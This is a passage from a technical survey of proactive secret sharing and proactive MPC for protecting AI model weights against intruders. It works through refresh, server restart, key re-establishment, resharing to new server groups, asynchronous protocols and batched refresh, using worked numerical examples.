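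The paper is a theoretical preprint from May 2026, and its scheme is far from practical use. The servers would need quantum computers, presumably ones that can keep a delicate state intact from one refresh to the next. Cryptographers also have no construction of extractable witness encryption that is efficient or rests on well-studied assumptions. For someone protecting model weights now, the impossibility result matters most, because it shows that no refresh protocol on ordinary computers can avoid the deletion problem, however cleverly it is designed.

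### Restarting from clean code

A refresh does not remove intruders, so it protects only against those who leave or are removed some other way. Someone who controls server 1 throughout the refresh receives the same updates as the server and reads its new share, 4. They can then take as long as they need to find a second server to compromise, whether the servers refresh every week or every hour.

Herzberg and colleagues assume that a server is rebooted as soon as anyone detects an attack, and that the reboot removes the intruder. They need to trust the administrators only to install the right programs and public keys, because a reboot exposes no secrets to them. However, the other servers cannot detect a semi-honest intruder, so it is safer to restart every server on a schedule. Falk and colleagues restart each server at the beginning of each refresh, so that the new share arrives on a clean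 machine. The restart restores the program but not the data, so a share that the intruder altered remains wrong until the other servers repair it.

*Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, by Castro and Liskov, describes a working system that restarts its servers on a schedule. A hardware timer periodically interrupts the server and hands control to a small monitoring program in read-only memory. The monitor saves the server's data and reboots the server from a disk that a physical switch protects against writing. The server then sets up new keys, compares its data with the other servers' data, and replaces any parts that are corrupt or out of date.

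A restarting server is usually healthy, and taking it out of service could push the number of failed servers over the limit. Castro and Liskov therefore keep it working while it recovers and stagger the restarts. In their file server tests, frequent restarts left an attacker a window of only 2 to 10 minutes and had little effect on response times.

Their system protects a service from corruption but doesn't protect a secret from theft, since every server has a full copy of the data. Servers that hold shares can't compare data or fetch a good copy, because each share is different. They would need the public list and the masked repair procedure of the 1995 scheme. They could still use the restart mechanism. It also has weaker hardware requirements than earlier proactive schemes, which assumed that the whole program was in read-only memory.

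### Implants that survive a restart

Castro and Liskov suggest using the flash BIOS, the chip that holds the motherboard's start-up code, as read-only storage for the public keys. They assume that nobody can change it without physical access, which most motherboards of the time could enforce. Operators of large server fleets now commonly update firmware, built-in software like this start-up code, over the network. A modern server also has separate firmware in its management controller, network cards, drives and accelerators.

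An intruder who alters the motherboard's firmware controls the machine before the operating system loads and can tamper with even a clean copy of that system as it starts. Each scheduled restart runs the altered firmware again. Security researchers have found such firmware implants on real machines.

In Ostrovsky and Yung's model, such an implant is a pebble that the attacker never moves, and refresh still protects the secret as long as the attacker compromises at most t − 1 other servers in any epoch. It is worse if a single firmware flaw lets an intruder put implants in t + 1 identical servers. Chow and Herzberg (1995), in *Network Randomization Protocol*, recommended using servers with different architectures, in distant places and under different administrators. This advice is harder to follow for a large model, because the servers that run it together usually need similar accelerators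 and fast connections. An operator can also rewrite the firmware from outside, replace the machine, or use chips that check the firmware's signature at power-on, though the operator must still trust those chips.

### What an intruder can do with copied keys

A server that has erased its old data and restarted cleanly may still be exposed, because the intruder has its keys.

Suppose the intruder copied everything on server 3 before the refresh, including its share (16), its keys and the internal state of its random number generator. The operator then restarts the server. At the refresh, servers 1 and 2 send it the updates 6 and 15, and the intruder intercepts and decrypts both. Server 3's own contribution, 12, never leaves the machine, but the intruder can run the copied generator and get the same number. Adding 16, 6, 15 and 12 gives 49, which is 15 modulo 17, so the intruder now has server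 3's new share without having returned to the server.

If server 3 had drawn its contribution from fresh randomness, the intruder could not have worked out the 12. But the intruder could still have blocked server 3's messages, used the stolen keys to pose as server 3 and reported its share as lost. The repair procedure would then have the other servers send the masked values 9 and 12, which the intruder could use to work out the share, 15. A restarted server therefore needs random numbers that the intruder cannot predict and keys that the other servers can recognise as its own.

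### Unpredictable numbers without a physical source

*Maintaining security in the presence of transient faults* (Canetti and Herzberg, 1994) deals with servers that have no physical source of randomness after setup. In each round, every server uses its secret seed to compute a random-looking number for each of the others, then combines the numbers it receives into a new seed. A restarted server's seed becomes unpredictable again if at least one of those numbers came from a clean server over a link the intruder could not read. The scheme, known as proactive pseudorandomness, needs at least one clean server in each round and some secure links.

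Chow and Herzberg implemented the idea in software for IBM workstations. Their server combines each incoming number with its seed by exclusive or, a bitwise operation that cancels itself when repeated with the same number, and then runs the result through a pseudorandom generator. Without the generator, an intruder who knew the seed could send the same encrypted number twice. The second copy would cancel the first and restore the known seed, even though the intruder had never read the number.

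Chow and Herzberg considered random-number hardware expensive and uncommon. Many processors now have it built in, so the assumption that servers have it is easier to meet. Keys are the harder problem, and proactive pseudorandomness does not solve it because it already relies on messages that the intruder cannot read.

### Getting others to accept a new key

Many papers assume that the servers have permanently secure channels, which Falk and colleagues call an extremely strong assumption. In the 1995 scheme, each server signs its new public key with its old private key and broadcasts it. An intruder who copied the old key can also sign a false new key, but then everyone sees two valid announcements from one server and knows it has been broken into. An intruder who keeps doing this can stop the system but cannot learn the secret. This protection depends on a broadcast channel that nobody can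 block.

On an ordinary network, the intruder may be able to cut off server 3 and send only the false key to the others. Asking them to confirm the key they received does not help, because the intruder could have replaced server 3's stored keys for servers 1 and 2 while in control of it, and can now forge their confirmations.

Canetti and colleagues first published a solution in 1997 that gives every server the same public key in read-only memory. The servers hold shares of the matching private key and can only sign with it together. In every epoch, each server draws a new key pair and announces the public key. The servers agree on which key it announced and jointly sign a certificate for that key, which the server attaches to its messages. They then refresh their shares of the joint signing key. An intruder cannot obtain a second certificate for the same server in the same epoch. A server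 that fails to get its certificate raises an alarm that someone may be posing as it.

Producing the joint signature normally requires secure channels, and much of the paper explains how to remove that circularity. The solution works if the intruder controls fewer than half the servers and can tamper with only a limited number of links. New keys are most exposed when servers first announce them, because nobody can verify them yet. If an intruder floods the network with false announcements at that point, servers may fail to get certificates, but they will notice. Canetti and colleagues could not guarantee that servers would raise an alarm if the intruder deletes or changes messages on too many links.

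### The challenge and the signing device

Falk and colleagues replace the joint certificate with a small piece of hardware in each server, such as a YubiKey or the kind of secure chip found in an iPhone. The device signs messages with a private key that nobody can extract. An intruder who controls the server can make the device sign anything, but loses that ability at the restart. Every other server has the device's public key in read-only memory.

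It would not be enough for the device to sign the server's new key. While still in control, the intruder could have it sign false keys for future epochs and use them after the restart. The protocol prevents this by requiring the signature to include a number that did not exist earlier. For server 3 to give server 1 its new key, the steps are:

1. Server 3 restarts from clean code.
2. Server 1 draws a long random number, the challenge, and sends it to server 3.
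3. Server 3 uses fresh randomness to generate a new public and private key.
4. Its device signs a message that contains server 3's name, the new public key and the challenge.
5. Server 3 sends the public key and the signature to server 1.
6. Server 1 checks the signature against the device's public key, its own challenge and server 3's name. If everything matches, it uses the new key for the rest of the epoch.

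The servers repeat this in the other direction so that server 3 gets a new key for server 1. A signature the intruder obtained earlier works only if it contains the right challenge. With 128-bit challenges, the chance that any of a trillion signatures prepared in advance contains the right one is less than one in 10²⁶. An intruder without access to the device would have to forge a signature.

Other designs used more capable hardware for the same purpose. Castro and Liskov's security chips, for example, include a counter that never runs backwards, and the 2002 resharing paper by Cachin and colleagues suggested a chip with a trusted clock. The challenge makes the counter and the clock unnecessary. If a trusted public source issues one new random number per epoch, the servers can all use that number and skip step 2.

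Two servers can run this protocol without involving the rest, whereas the certificates require the whole group. With three servers, the saving in messages hardly matters. A small group benefits more from not having to run a joint signing scheme just to maintain its channels. But the protocol does not guarantee delivery, so an intruder who controls the network can still prevent two servers from agreeing on keys. It also does not protect against a firmware implant, which can use the signing device after every restart.

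### What no protocol can do

Falk and colleagues also explain why some such help is unavoidable. Suppose the intruder copies everything on server 3 and can still see every message sent to it after the operator restarts it. If server 3 has no fresh randomness, its next state depends only on data the intruder has copied and messages the intruder can see. The intruder can therefore run a duplicate of server 3 on another computer, feed it the same messages, and obtain every new key and share.

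The other servers cannot help server 3 by sending it random numbers, because they would have to encrypt the numbers with a key the intruder doesn't have, and server 3 needs fresh randomness to create that key. Authenticated links do not help if the intruder can read them. An intruder who copies one server after another eventually has up-to-date copies of t + 1 servers, and then no refresh protocol can keep the secret private.

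Fresh randomness solves this problem, but server 3 must still prove its identity. If it has neither secure hardware nor an authenticated link, the intruder has everything the server could use as proof. Both can generate a new key and announce it under server 3's name, and the other servers cannot tell which key is genuine. Canetti and colleagues avoid this only because they limit the number of links on which the intruder can tamper with the announcements.

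## Moving shares to a new group of servers (1997 to 2010)

Most of the refresh methods described so far keep the shares on the same servers, but a service that runs for years cannot count on keeping those servers. Machines wear out, newer accelerators make old ones uneconomical, and the operator may change data centres or hosting companies.

Schultz (2007) points out in *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing* that even a repaired server is in effect a new one, because it needs new keys after a break-in. Schultz also recommends replacing machines regularly, even when nothing seems wrong, because an intruder can let compromised servers run normally while breaking into others.

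The number of shares needed to recover the secret (the threshold) may have to change too. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, imagine an enemy who permanently takes over some shareholders. The others can refresh their shares and exclude the compromised shareholders. But if the enemy is about to take over more, another refresh with the same threshold will not help. Desmedt and Jajodia also mention organisations that act by majority, such as the United Nations, where the threshold has to rise as members join.

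The obvious way to change the group, rebuilding the secret on one machine and sharing it again, would expose every secret to an attacker on that machine. Wong, Wang and Wing rejected it for this reason in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems* (2002), where the secrets were archived medical, tax and classified records. A model's owner could instead deal new shares from an offline copy, but would have to load the complete weights onto a working machine each time.

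### Sharing the shares

In Desmedt and Jajodia's solution, called resharing, the old servers send pieces of their shares to the new group. In the running example, a refresh left three servers with the shares 4, 1 and 15 of the secret 7. These shares lie on the line 7 + 14x, modulo 17. Suppose the operator wants to move the secret to five new servers and require three shares to recover it, which raises t from 1 to 2.

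Old servers 1 and 2 can do this without the third, because their shares determine the secret: 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. The multipliers 2 and −1 are called Lagrange coefficients. They depend only on which servers take part, not on the shares. Server i's coefficient is

bᵢ = the product of j / (j − i) over every other participating server j.

For servers 1 and 2 this gives b₁ = 2/(2 − 1) = 2 and b₂ = 1/(1 − 2) = −1.

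Each of the two servers now acts as a dealer whose secret is its own share. Recovery should require three new shares, so both servers draw polynomials of degree 2. Server 1 draws 4 + x + 2x² and server 2 draws 1 + 3x + x². Each privately sends one piece to every new server, which multiplies the piece from server 1 by 2 and the piece from server 2 by −1, then adds the results.

| | New server 1 | New server 2 | New server 3 | New server 4 | New server 5 |
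|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece from old server 1 (4 + x + 2x²) | 7 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Piece from old server 2 (1 + 3x + x²) | 5 | 11 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| New share (twice the first piece minus the second, modulo 17) | 9 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 9 |

The same combination of the two polynomials, 2(4 + x + 2x²) − (1 + 3x + x²), gives the new polynomial, 7 + 16x + 3x². Its constant term is the secret, 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. This is the calculation that recovers the secret from the old shares, but no server carried it out. Any three new servers can recover the secret. For servers 1, 2 and 3, the coefficients are 3, −3 and 1, and 3 × 9 − 3 × 0 + 14 = 41, which is 7 modulo 17. For servers 3, 4 and 5, the coefficients are 10, −15 and 6, and 10 × 14 − 15 × 0 + 6 × 9 = 194, which is also 7 modulo 17.

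The new group can include some, all or none of the old servers. Desmedt and Jajodia prove that the method works for a wide class of sharing schemes, including some in which only particular combinations of people, rather than any t + 1, can open the secret. Shares of an RSA key grow at every move, because the servers must not know the modulus used for arithmetic on the shares. When weights are shared modulo a public prime, the shares stay the same size however often they move.

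### Counting break-ins across two groups

A careless transfer can expose the secret even if each group stays within its limit on break-ins. Suppose old server 1 copies its share, 4, to a new machine and shuts down. An intruder who stole the 15 from old server 3 last month breaks into the new machine and finds the 4. Each group has had only one break-in, but the two shares lie on the same line and reveal the secret, 7.

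After resharing, the old and new shares lie on different polynomials, so the operator can count break-ins separately for each group. The attacker can hold up to t shares from the old group and up to t′ from the new one without learning the secret, where t′ is the new limit. Wong and colleagues prove this by counting equations. There are t + t′ + 1 unknowns: the secret, the t other coefficients of the old polynomial and the t′ other coefficients of the new one. Each stolen share supplies one equation, so the attacker has at most t + t′ equations, which is one too few.

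In the example, an intruder may have the 4 from old server 1 and the 9 and 0 from new servers 1 and 2. If the old polynomial is s + ax and the new one is s + bx + cx², the intruder knows that

s + a = 4, s + b + c = 9 and s + 2b + 4c = 0 (mod 17).

The true secret, 7, satisfies these with a = 14, b = 16 and c = 3. A secret of 0 satisfies them with a = 4, b = 1 and c = 8, and each of the other 15 candidates also has exactly one solution. Three shares from the new group would be enough to recover the secret, but one of the intruder's three comes from a different polynomial.

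A machine that belongs to both groups counts towards both limits if an intruder controls it during the move, as in a refresh with fixed servers. If the old and new machines share an administrator or run the same software, one mistake can let an intruder into machines in both groups, which also counts towards both limits.

### Retired servers that keep their shares

Moving the shares to new servers protects the secret only if enough of the old servers erase their shares, but a retired server is unlikely to be erased carefully. Its operator may have stopped installing security updates, or a reseller may already have its drives.

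Desmedt and Jajodia work out that at least n − t of the old servers must erase everything, so that the remaining t cannot recover the secret. In a group of three with t = 1, two must do so. They must erase the pieces they sent as well as their shares, because the pieces in each column of the table are shares of a new server's share. Anyone who finds the 7 and the 5 sent to new server 1 can compute its new share, 2 × 7 − 5 = 9.

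This count covers what the retired servers still hold, but not what an intruder copied from them earlier. Suppose old server 3 keeps its share, 15, while the other two erase theirs properly, which satisfies the rule. An intruder who copied server 1's share, 4, before the move and buys server 3's drive a year later can still recover the secret, 7. For privacy, the old epoch effectively lasts until nobody can read its remaining shares.

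The new group requires three shares to recover the secret, but two old shares are still enough. An operator who raises the threshold because of a new threat therefore gets the full benefit only after the old shares are destroyed.

### Raising and lowering the threshold

In resharing, the threshold depends on the degree of the polynomials the old servers draw. They drew quadratics to raise t from 1 to 2, and three servers could later return it to 1 by drawing straight lines. Refreshing by adding zero can raise the degree, by adding quadratics that are zero at x = 0, but cannot lower it, because no server knows the old polynomial's highest coefficient and so none can cancel it.

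Schultz treats the threshold t as an estimate of how easily attackers can get into the servers. An operator might raise t when a flaw in Windows is discovered and lower it again once the flaw is patched. A higher t also requires more servers. With n = 2t + 1, raising t from 1 to 2 increases the number of servers from three to five.

Wong and colleagues' archive prototype automatically sets the threshold according to the size of the group, so five servers require three shares and three servers require two. When a server joins or leaves, the others detect the change and reshare. This preserves the balance between secrecy and the risk of loss, but an attacker who knocks two of five servers off the network might cause the rest to reshare with a lower threshold, and then need two shares instead of three. The prototype's software for tracking membership assumes that servers fail by accident, not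 through attacks. For model weights, it would be safer to let the group replace machines automatically but require a person's approval to lower the threshold.

### A false share that passes the usual check

A malicious old server can share the wrong number and still follow every other rule. Suppose old server 2 shares 5 instead of its true share, 1, using the polynomial 5 + 3x + x². The new servers receive the pieces 9, 15, 6, 16 and 11 from it. When they combine these with the pieces from server 1, they get 5, 13, 10, 13 and 5. These are consistent with each other, but they are shares of 3 instead of the real secret, which is lost if the old servers then erase their shares.

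Feldman's commitments, which catch false updates in the 1995 scheme, do not on their own catch a server that reshares a false value. Suppose server 2 publishes commitments to the coefficients it actually used, again as powers of 8 modulo 103: 8⁵ = 14, 8³ = 100 and 8¹ = 8. New server 1 checks its piece, 9, by comparing 8⁹ with 14 × 100 × 8. Both are 76, so the piece passes. The other four pieces pass too, because the check shows only that all the pieces come from one polynomial. In a refresh by adding zero, everyone knows that the constant term should be zero, but in resharing it should be the sending server's old share, which the new servers have never seen.

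Wong and Wing (2001) pointed out in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution* that consistent pieces are necessary but not sufficient. In the archive paper, Wong and colleagues found the same gap in an earlier refresh scheme for RSA keys, which its designers had suggested could also be used to change the group of servers.

Their remedy uses one more public value, g^s, where s is the secret. Every old server keeps it alongside its share and sends it to the new group. A new server takes the commitments to the old shares and combines them with the Lagrange coefficients, this time as exponents:

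g^s = (g^s₁)^b₁ · (g^s₂)^b₂ · … (mod P),

where sᵢ is the share of old server i. In the example, g^s is 8⁷ = 72. Honest servers commit to their shares with 8⁴ = 79 and 8¹ = 8, and 79² divided by 8 is 72, modulo 103. If server 2 commits to 5 instead, the calculation is 79² divided by 14, which gives 100, so the new servers reject the transfer.

The failed check does not show which server cheated. Server 1 could have caused the same mismatch, and malicious servers can also lie about g^s. Only t + 1 old servers take part, and up to t of them may be malicious, so the new servers cannot rely on a majority vote among these dealers. Wong and colleagues' protocol starts again with another set of t + 1 old servers until everything matches.

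If t servers are malicious and n = 2t + 1, only one possible set of dealers consists entirely of honest servers. In the worst case, the group has to restart twice with three servers, nine times with five and 352,715 times with 21. The new servers could avoid most of these restarts by asking all the old servers, not just the dealers, for the public list of share commitments that the 1995 scheme maintains. The version that most of them hold would show whose commitment was false.

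Wong and colleagues also assume that every new server is honest. The new servers keep their shares only if all of them report success, so a single malicious new server can stop the transfer. The check also publishes g^s, so weights of only 16 bits would need one of the remedies that Herzberg and colleagues proposed against guessing.

### Epochs without a common clock

These protocols assume that messages arrive on time, but messages on the open internet may be late, and an attacker can delay them deliberately. If a server misses a deadline, the others may treat it as faulty, which reduces the number of real break-ins the system can tolerate. Protocols for asynchronous networks avoid this by setting no deadlines for messages. Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse noted in *APSS* (2005) that this makes them less vulnerable to attacks that slow down machines or the network.

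Without a common clock, servers cannot all start and end an epoch at the same fixed times. Each server can start a refresh by its own clock, but its old epoch ends only when it has erased its old share and the keys that protect it. Some servers may therefore be using new shares while others still hold old ones. The limit of t compromised servers has to hold until the last honest server has finished, however long that takes. An attacker who delays a weekly handover by three weeks has up to four weeks instead of one to collect shares from the servers that are still waiting.

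Schultz describes an attack on a server that has fallen behind. The attacker isolates the server from the network and tricks it into revealing its secret data without breaking into it. Suppose the attacker breaks into one server in the old epoch, the most that t = 1 allows, copies its share, and cuts off server 2. After the other servers finish the handover and erase their shares, the attacker breaks into them and takes their signing keys. Because server 2 cannot detect that the old epoch is over, the attacker can use these keys to sign messages dated to that epoch, instructing server 2 to transfer its share to the attacker's machines.

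Schultz shows that the servers need forward-secure signatures to prevent this. Each server changes its private key every epoch so that the new key cannot sign for earlier epochs, and it erases the old key along with the old share. An intruder who arrives after the handover then cannot forge the instructions.

### Why asynchronous groups are larger

The new servers must also agree on which old servers' pieces to use. With old servers 1 and 2, the coefficients are 2 and −1. With servers 1 and 3, they are 10 and 8, modulo 17, and 10 × 4 + 8 × 15 = 160, which is again 7. Either pair can transfer the secret correctly. But if some new servers combine the pieces from one pair and the rest use the other pair, the two groups' shares lie on different polynomials and cannot be reliably combined to recover the secret.

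Reaching agreement without a clock usually takes at least 3t + 1 servers instead of 2t + 1. Up to t servers may never answer, so each server must be ready to decide after hearing from n − t servers, including itself. With three servers and t = 1, n − t is two.

Suppose server 2 is malicious and messages between servers 1 and 3 are delayed. Server 2 tells server 1 that it supports one choice and tells server 3 that it supports another. Each honest server has then heard from two servers, counting itself, so they go ahead with different choices. If they then erase their old shares, the secret may be lost.

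With four servers, each decision needs the support of three. Any two sets of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest and supports only one choice. In general, two sets of n − t servers share at least n − 2t members. This overlap must be greater than t, so n must be at least 3t + 1. Raising t from 1 to 2 therefore raises the minimum from four servers to seven.

### Choosing whose contributions count

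In *Asynchronous Verifiable Secret Sharing and Proactive Cryptosystems*, Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues (2002) describe a refresh in which every server splits its share into pieces and distributes them to the recipients, who also exchange messages with one another. If one honest server completes a sharing, the other honest servers eventually do too, even if the server distributing the pieces stops halfway. The servers then choose a set of completed sharings using a Byzantine agreement protocol, which brings honest servers to the same decision when others lie, and they all combine the pieces from that set. The number of messages per sharing grows with the square of the number of servers, and each refresh involves one sharing per server.

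Zhou and colleagues' scheme doesn't require the servers to agree on a single result. Several servers may coordinate a refresh at the same time, and each attempt can produce a complete set of new shares of the same secret. The sets are labeled so that servers don't mix them. The scheme uses replicated sharing, where each summand is missing from a different set of t servers. With four servers and t = 1, there are four summands, and each server holds three. With ten servers and t = 3, there are 120, and each server holds 84. That is acceptable for a key of a few dozen bytes, but for a model, every server would have to store 84 times the size of the weights.

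Schultz wanted to support changing groups without this growth, which he also criticises in the protocol of Wong and colleagues. His supervisor was Barbara Liskov, who had worked on the restart system described earlier. With Moses Liskov, they announced the design in *Mobile proactive secret sharing* (2008) and published it at length in *MPSS* (2010).

The method combines two steps of the 1995 scheme, the refresh that adds zero and the masked repair. The old servers jointly draw one zero polynomial for the refresh and, for each new server, a mask polynomial that is zero at that server's position. Each old server adds its values of both polynomials to its old share and sends the result to the new server.

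Suppose the old line is 7 + 14x and the old servers draw 5x as the first polynomial. For a new server at position 4, they draw 3(x − 4) as the mask. Old server 1 sends 4 + 5 − 9 = 0 and old server 2 sends 1 + 10 − 6 = 5. The new server finds the masked line through these points, 5x − 5, and evaluates it at x = 4 to get its share, 15, which lies on the refreshed line 7 + 2x. At x = 0 the masked line gives −5, or 12, so the new server does not learn the secret.

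Each old server proposes contributions to these random polynomials, and one of them, the coordinator, chooses which proposals to use. The servers then run an agreement protocol on this choice, so that a malicious coordinator cannot give different sets to different servers. If the coordinator fails, another server takes over. The chosen set must contain at least t + 1 proposals, so that at least one comes from an honest server.

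In the 1995 scheme, an accused server responds by publishing the value it sent. This does not work without deadlines, because a silent server may be dishonest or have a slow connection. Schultz and colleagues' scheme can still choose valid proposals without resolving the dispute, because the accuser and the accused cannot both be honest. They also offer a faster version in which the accuser can prove the fault, using a form of encryption that lets others check the disputed message without learning the accuser's remaining secrets.

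Schultz compares his protocol analytically with those of Cachin and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, counting the bytes each honest server sends and the rounds of communication in a case without faults, an average case and a worst case. Using a coordinator reduces communication most when the coordinator is honest, which he expects to be usual. In the worst case, the servers may have to try several coordinators before a handover succeeds.

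The calculation covers the transfer of one secret, such as a signing key. A model shared in small blocks has billions of secrets, and all of them must reach the new group before the old servers can erase anything.

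## Refreshing many values at once (2014 to 2023)

In the 1995 refresh, every server sends every other server one number per secret, so ten servers exchange 90 numbers. That is negligible for a signing key, but servers holding a model would exchange 90 numbers for every weight or small block of weights in every epoch. The total per secret also grows with the square of the number of servers.

Baron and colleagues reduced this in a paper posted in 2013 and published in 2014. In their scheme, the servers encode several secrets in one polynomial and generate several masks from one exchange of messages.

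### Several secrets on one polynomial

An ordinary Shamir polynomial hides one secret, its value at x = 0. Packed sharing, a technique from 1992, hides ℓ secrets as the polynomial's values at ℓ points where no server has a share. The dealer sets those ℓ values to the secrets, picks t more values at random, and takes the one polynomial of degree at most t + ℓ − 1 that fits them. Any t + ℓ shares are enough to recover all the secrets, while t shares reveal nothing about them.

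Suppose five servers share the secrets 7 and 4 modulo 17, with t = 1 and ℓ = 2. The dealer places 7 at x = 0 and 4 at x = −1. A quadratic that fits both has the form 7 + (c + 3)x + cx². The dealer draws c = 2 at random, which gives the polynomial 7 + 5x + 2x² and the shares 14, 8, 6, 8 and 14. Any three servers can recover both secrets.

An intruder with one share learns nothing about the secrets, because every pair of candidate secrets fits that share with exactly one polynomial. With two shares, the intruder still doesn't know either secret but learns how they are related. The shares 14 and 8 from servers 1 and 2 fit only pairs in which the second secret is three times the first (3 × 7 = 21, or 4 modulo 17), which cuts the 289 possible pairs to 17. If the five servers used a polynomial of the same degree for a single secret, they could tolerate two compromised servers, so packing the second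 secret lowers t from 2 to 1.

To refresh the shares, each server draws a random multiple of x(x + 1), which is zero at both x = 0 and x = −1. If these polynomials add up to 3x(x + 1), the updates are 6, 1, 2, 9 and 5, and the new shares are 3, 9, 8, 0 and 2. The new shares lie on 7 + 8x + 5x², which still gives 7 at x = 0 and 4 at x = −1. The servers exchange 20 numbers, the same as for one secret.

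Packing also saves storage. Each server holds one number for every ℓ weights, so in this example its share is about half the size of the model.

Computing on packed shares is more awkward. Multiplying two sets of shares doubles the degree of the polynomial, here from 2 to 4, so recovering the product takes all five servers. The servers can also combine only values in matching positions, such as the first secret of one block with the first of another. Baron and colleagues therefore rearrange the secrets before each layer of a computation. This takes a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the layer's width.

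### More masks from the same messages

In the earlier refresh example, three servers drew 2x, 5x and 4x and added them to get one mask, 11x. Adding them protects the mask from an intruder who knows one of the three contributions. But the two contributions the intruder doesn't know contain enough randomness for two masks. To get a second mask, the servers can multiply the contributions by 1, 2 and 3 before adding them, which gives 2x + 10x + 12x = 24x, or 7x modulo 17. They then use 11x to refresh one secret and 7x to refresh another. Each server can compute its values of both masks from the numbers it already received.

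If all servers follow the protocol, n contributions can yield n − t masks in this way. The multipliers come from a hyper-invertible matrix, a table of numbers in which every square block left after deleting rows and columns can be inverted. Baron and colleagues use the same kind of matrix to catch cheating. The servers mix their sharings with random ones, and each server opens and checks one of the resulting combinations. The random sharings prevent the checking server from learning anything about the secrets.

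The number of secrets per polynomial and the number of masks per exchange can both grow in proportion to n. Together they cancel the n² factor in the 1995 scheme, so the average traffic per secret stays constant as the group grows. There is also an overhead that depends on n but not on the number of secrets, and it hardly matters when there are billions of secrets.

The basic version of the scheme tolerates only n/8 compromised servers, with ℓ at most n/4. The tolerance is this low partly because the servers settle a dispute by marking both the accuser and the accused as corrupt, whereas the 1995 scheme works out who is lying. Marking both saves messages but lets each malicious server remove an honest one, which Baron and colleagues say lowers the limit on compromised servers from n/4 to n/8.

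They raise the tolerated fraction of compromised servers again by replacing each server with a committee whose members run MPC to act as one participant. With suitably chosen committees, the scheme tolerates any fraction below a third, or below a half if the owner accepts a negligible chance of failure. The committees have to grow as the fraction approaches these limits, so the method suits large networks.

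### Random values prepared in advance

Servers that multiply shared values use up random numbers that none of them knows. In Baron and colleagues' protocol, the servers add a shared random value to the product and reveal the sum. If the product is 7 and the random value is 12, the sum modulo 17 is 2, and nobody can work out the 7 from it. Many MPC systems prepare a large stock of such random values beforehand to reduce the work needed during the later computation.

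Baron and colleagues point out that a mobile adversary can steal this stock gradually, just as it can steal a secret. An intruder might copy server 1's part of the stock in March and server 2's in April, work out that one of the values is 12, and subtract it when the servers reveal the sum. Refreshing the shares of the weights does not prevent this, so the servers must either refresh the stock as well, which takes a lot of work, or prepare the values shortly before they need them. Baron and colleagues do the latter, generating each value within a few layers of the computation that uses it.

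An operator who refreshes weekly could prepare a week's stock at a time, as long as the servers use it up or erase it before the epoch ends.

### Moving a batch to new servers

The 2014 scheme keeps the same servers, and using its masks to move secrets to new ones would be unsafe. Suppose, working modulo 17, the old servers share the secret 7 on the line 7 + 14x and add the mask 5x, which gives 7 + 2x. An intruder who breaks into only one server in each group can then recover the secret. On old server 1, the intruder finds the share 4 and the mask value 5, which add up to 9, the new line's value at x = 1. On a new server at x = 4, the intruder finds the share 15. These two points give the slope, (15 − 9) / 3 = 2, and the secret, 9 − 2 = 7.

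Schultz's protocol avoids this with a separate mask for every new server, but that takes traffic of at least n² to move about n secrets. *Communication-Optimal Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups* (Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues, 2015) gives a method that needs less traffic. The old servers split their shares into pieces and combine these with pieces of random sharings. Each new server can then assemble its share of the refreshed polynomial, and no old server learns any value of the mask.

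The average traffic per secret is again constant, and the scheme again tolerates the compromise of just under a third or a half of the servers. The number of servers can at most double or halve in one move. The scheme suits weights in one respect, because it was designed for large files, for which refreshing and repairing shares becomes the bottleneck as servers are added.

### When intruders may control most of the servers

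An owner may want to tolerate more than half of the servers being compromised. *Proactive Secure Multiparty Computation with a Dishonest Majority*, by Eldefrawy, Ostrovsky and colleagues, presents an MPC protocol that protects the inputs even if an intruder reads the data of n − 3 of the n servers in one epoch. If the compromised servers are malicious, the inputs stay private as long as there are fewer than n/2 − 1 of them, but they can delay the computation by repeatedly forcing a step to restart.

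The limit also depends on how many servers the operator restarts at once. If seven of ten servers can restore the shares of the other three, an intruder on those seven can work out the same three shares.

Packing is hard to combine with a high threshold because each extra secret on an ordinary polynomial lowers t by one. In *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities*, Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux (2019) reduced the loss to √ℓ by using polynomials in two variables, x and y. Each server holds the polynomial obtained by setting x to that server's position, and the secrets lie at points where x = y.

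With ten servers and four secrets, an ordinary packed polynomial of degree 8 would tolerate five compromised servers, while the two-variable version tolerates seven. The limit of seven comes from the repair of lost shares. Nine servers help the tenth, and their masks protect only values that belong to a pair of honest helpers. If seven of the nine are compromised, the two honest ones protect 2 × 2 = 4 values, just enough to hide the four secrets.

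The protocol can batch up to n − 2 secrets. With full batches, total traffic per secret grows with n², compared with n⁴ for the earlier scheme of this kind. Its security relies on the discrete logarithm problem being hard, and more than one or two malicious servers can stop it from finishing. Storage is also a drawback for model weights, because each server holds n − 1 numbers per batch, which makes its share larger than the model even when batches are full. *Communication-Efficient Proactive MPC for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2021) extended this line of work from storing secrets to computing on them.

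### Sending to a few neighbours

Batching spreads the work of a refresh over many secrets, but every server still sends messages to every other server. Falk and colleagues showed in 2023 that servers don't need to do this, even for a single secret. In their scheme, which uses additive sharing, each server splits its share into random pieces at each refresh and sends them to a fixed number of neighbours. Its new share is the sum of the pieces it receives.

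With three servers, each server's two neighbours are all the other servers, so sending only to neighbours saves nothing, but the arithmetic is the same. The secret 7 has the shares 5, 11 and 8, modulo 17. Server 1 sends 9 to server 2 and 13 to server 3. Server 2 sends 6 to server 3 and 5 to server 1, and server 3 sends 10 to server 1 and 15 to server 2. The new shares are 15, 7 and 2, which add up to 24, which is 7 modulo 17.

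When each server has few neighbours, an intruder can learn a server's share without breaking into that server, by controlling either all the servers that sent it pieces or all those that will receive its pieces at the next refresh. Falk and colleagues therefore guarantee that the secret stays private, but not that every honest server's share does.

Their proof relies on an honest path, a chain with one uncompromised server from each epoch, in which each server sends a piece to the next. Suppose server 1 is honest before the refresh in the example and server 2 is honest after it. Adding 3 to server 1's old share, to the piece it sends to server 2, and to server 2's new share changes them to 8, 12 and 10. Every server's sums are still correct and every number the intruder can see is the same, but the secret is now 10. Adding a different number can give any other secret, and all of them are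 equally likely. The same holds over thousands of epochs if the path is unbroken.

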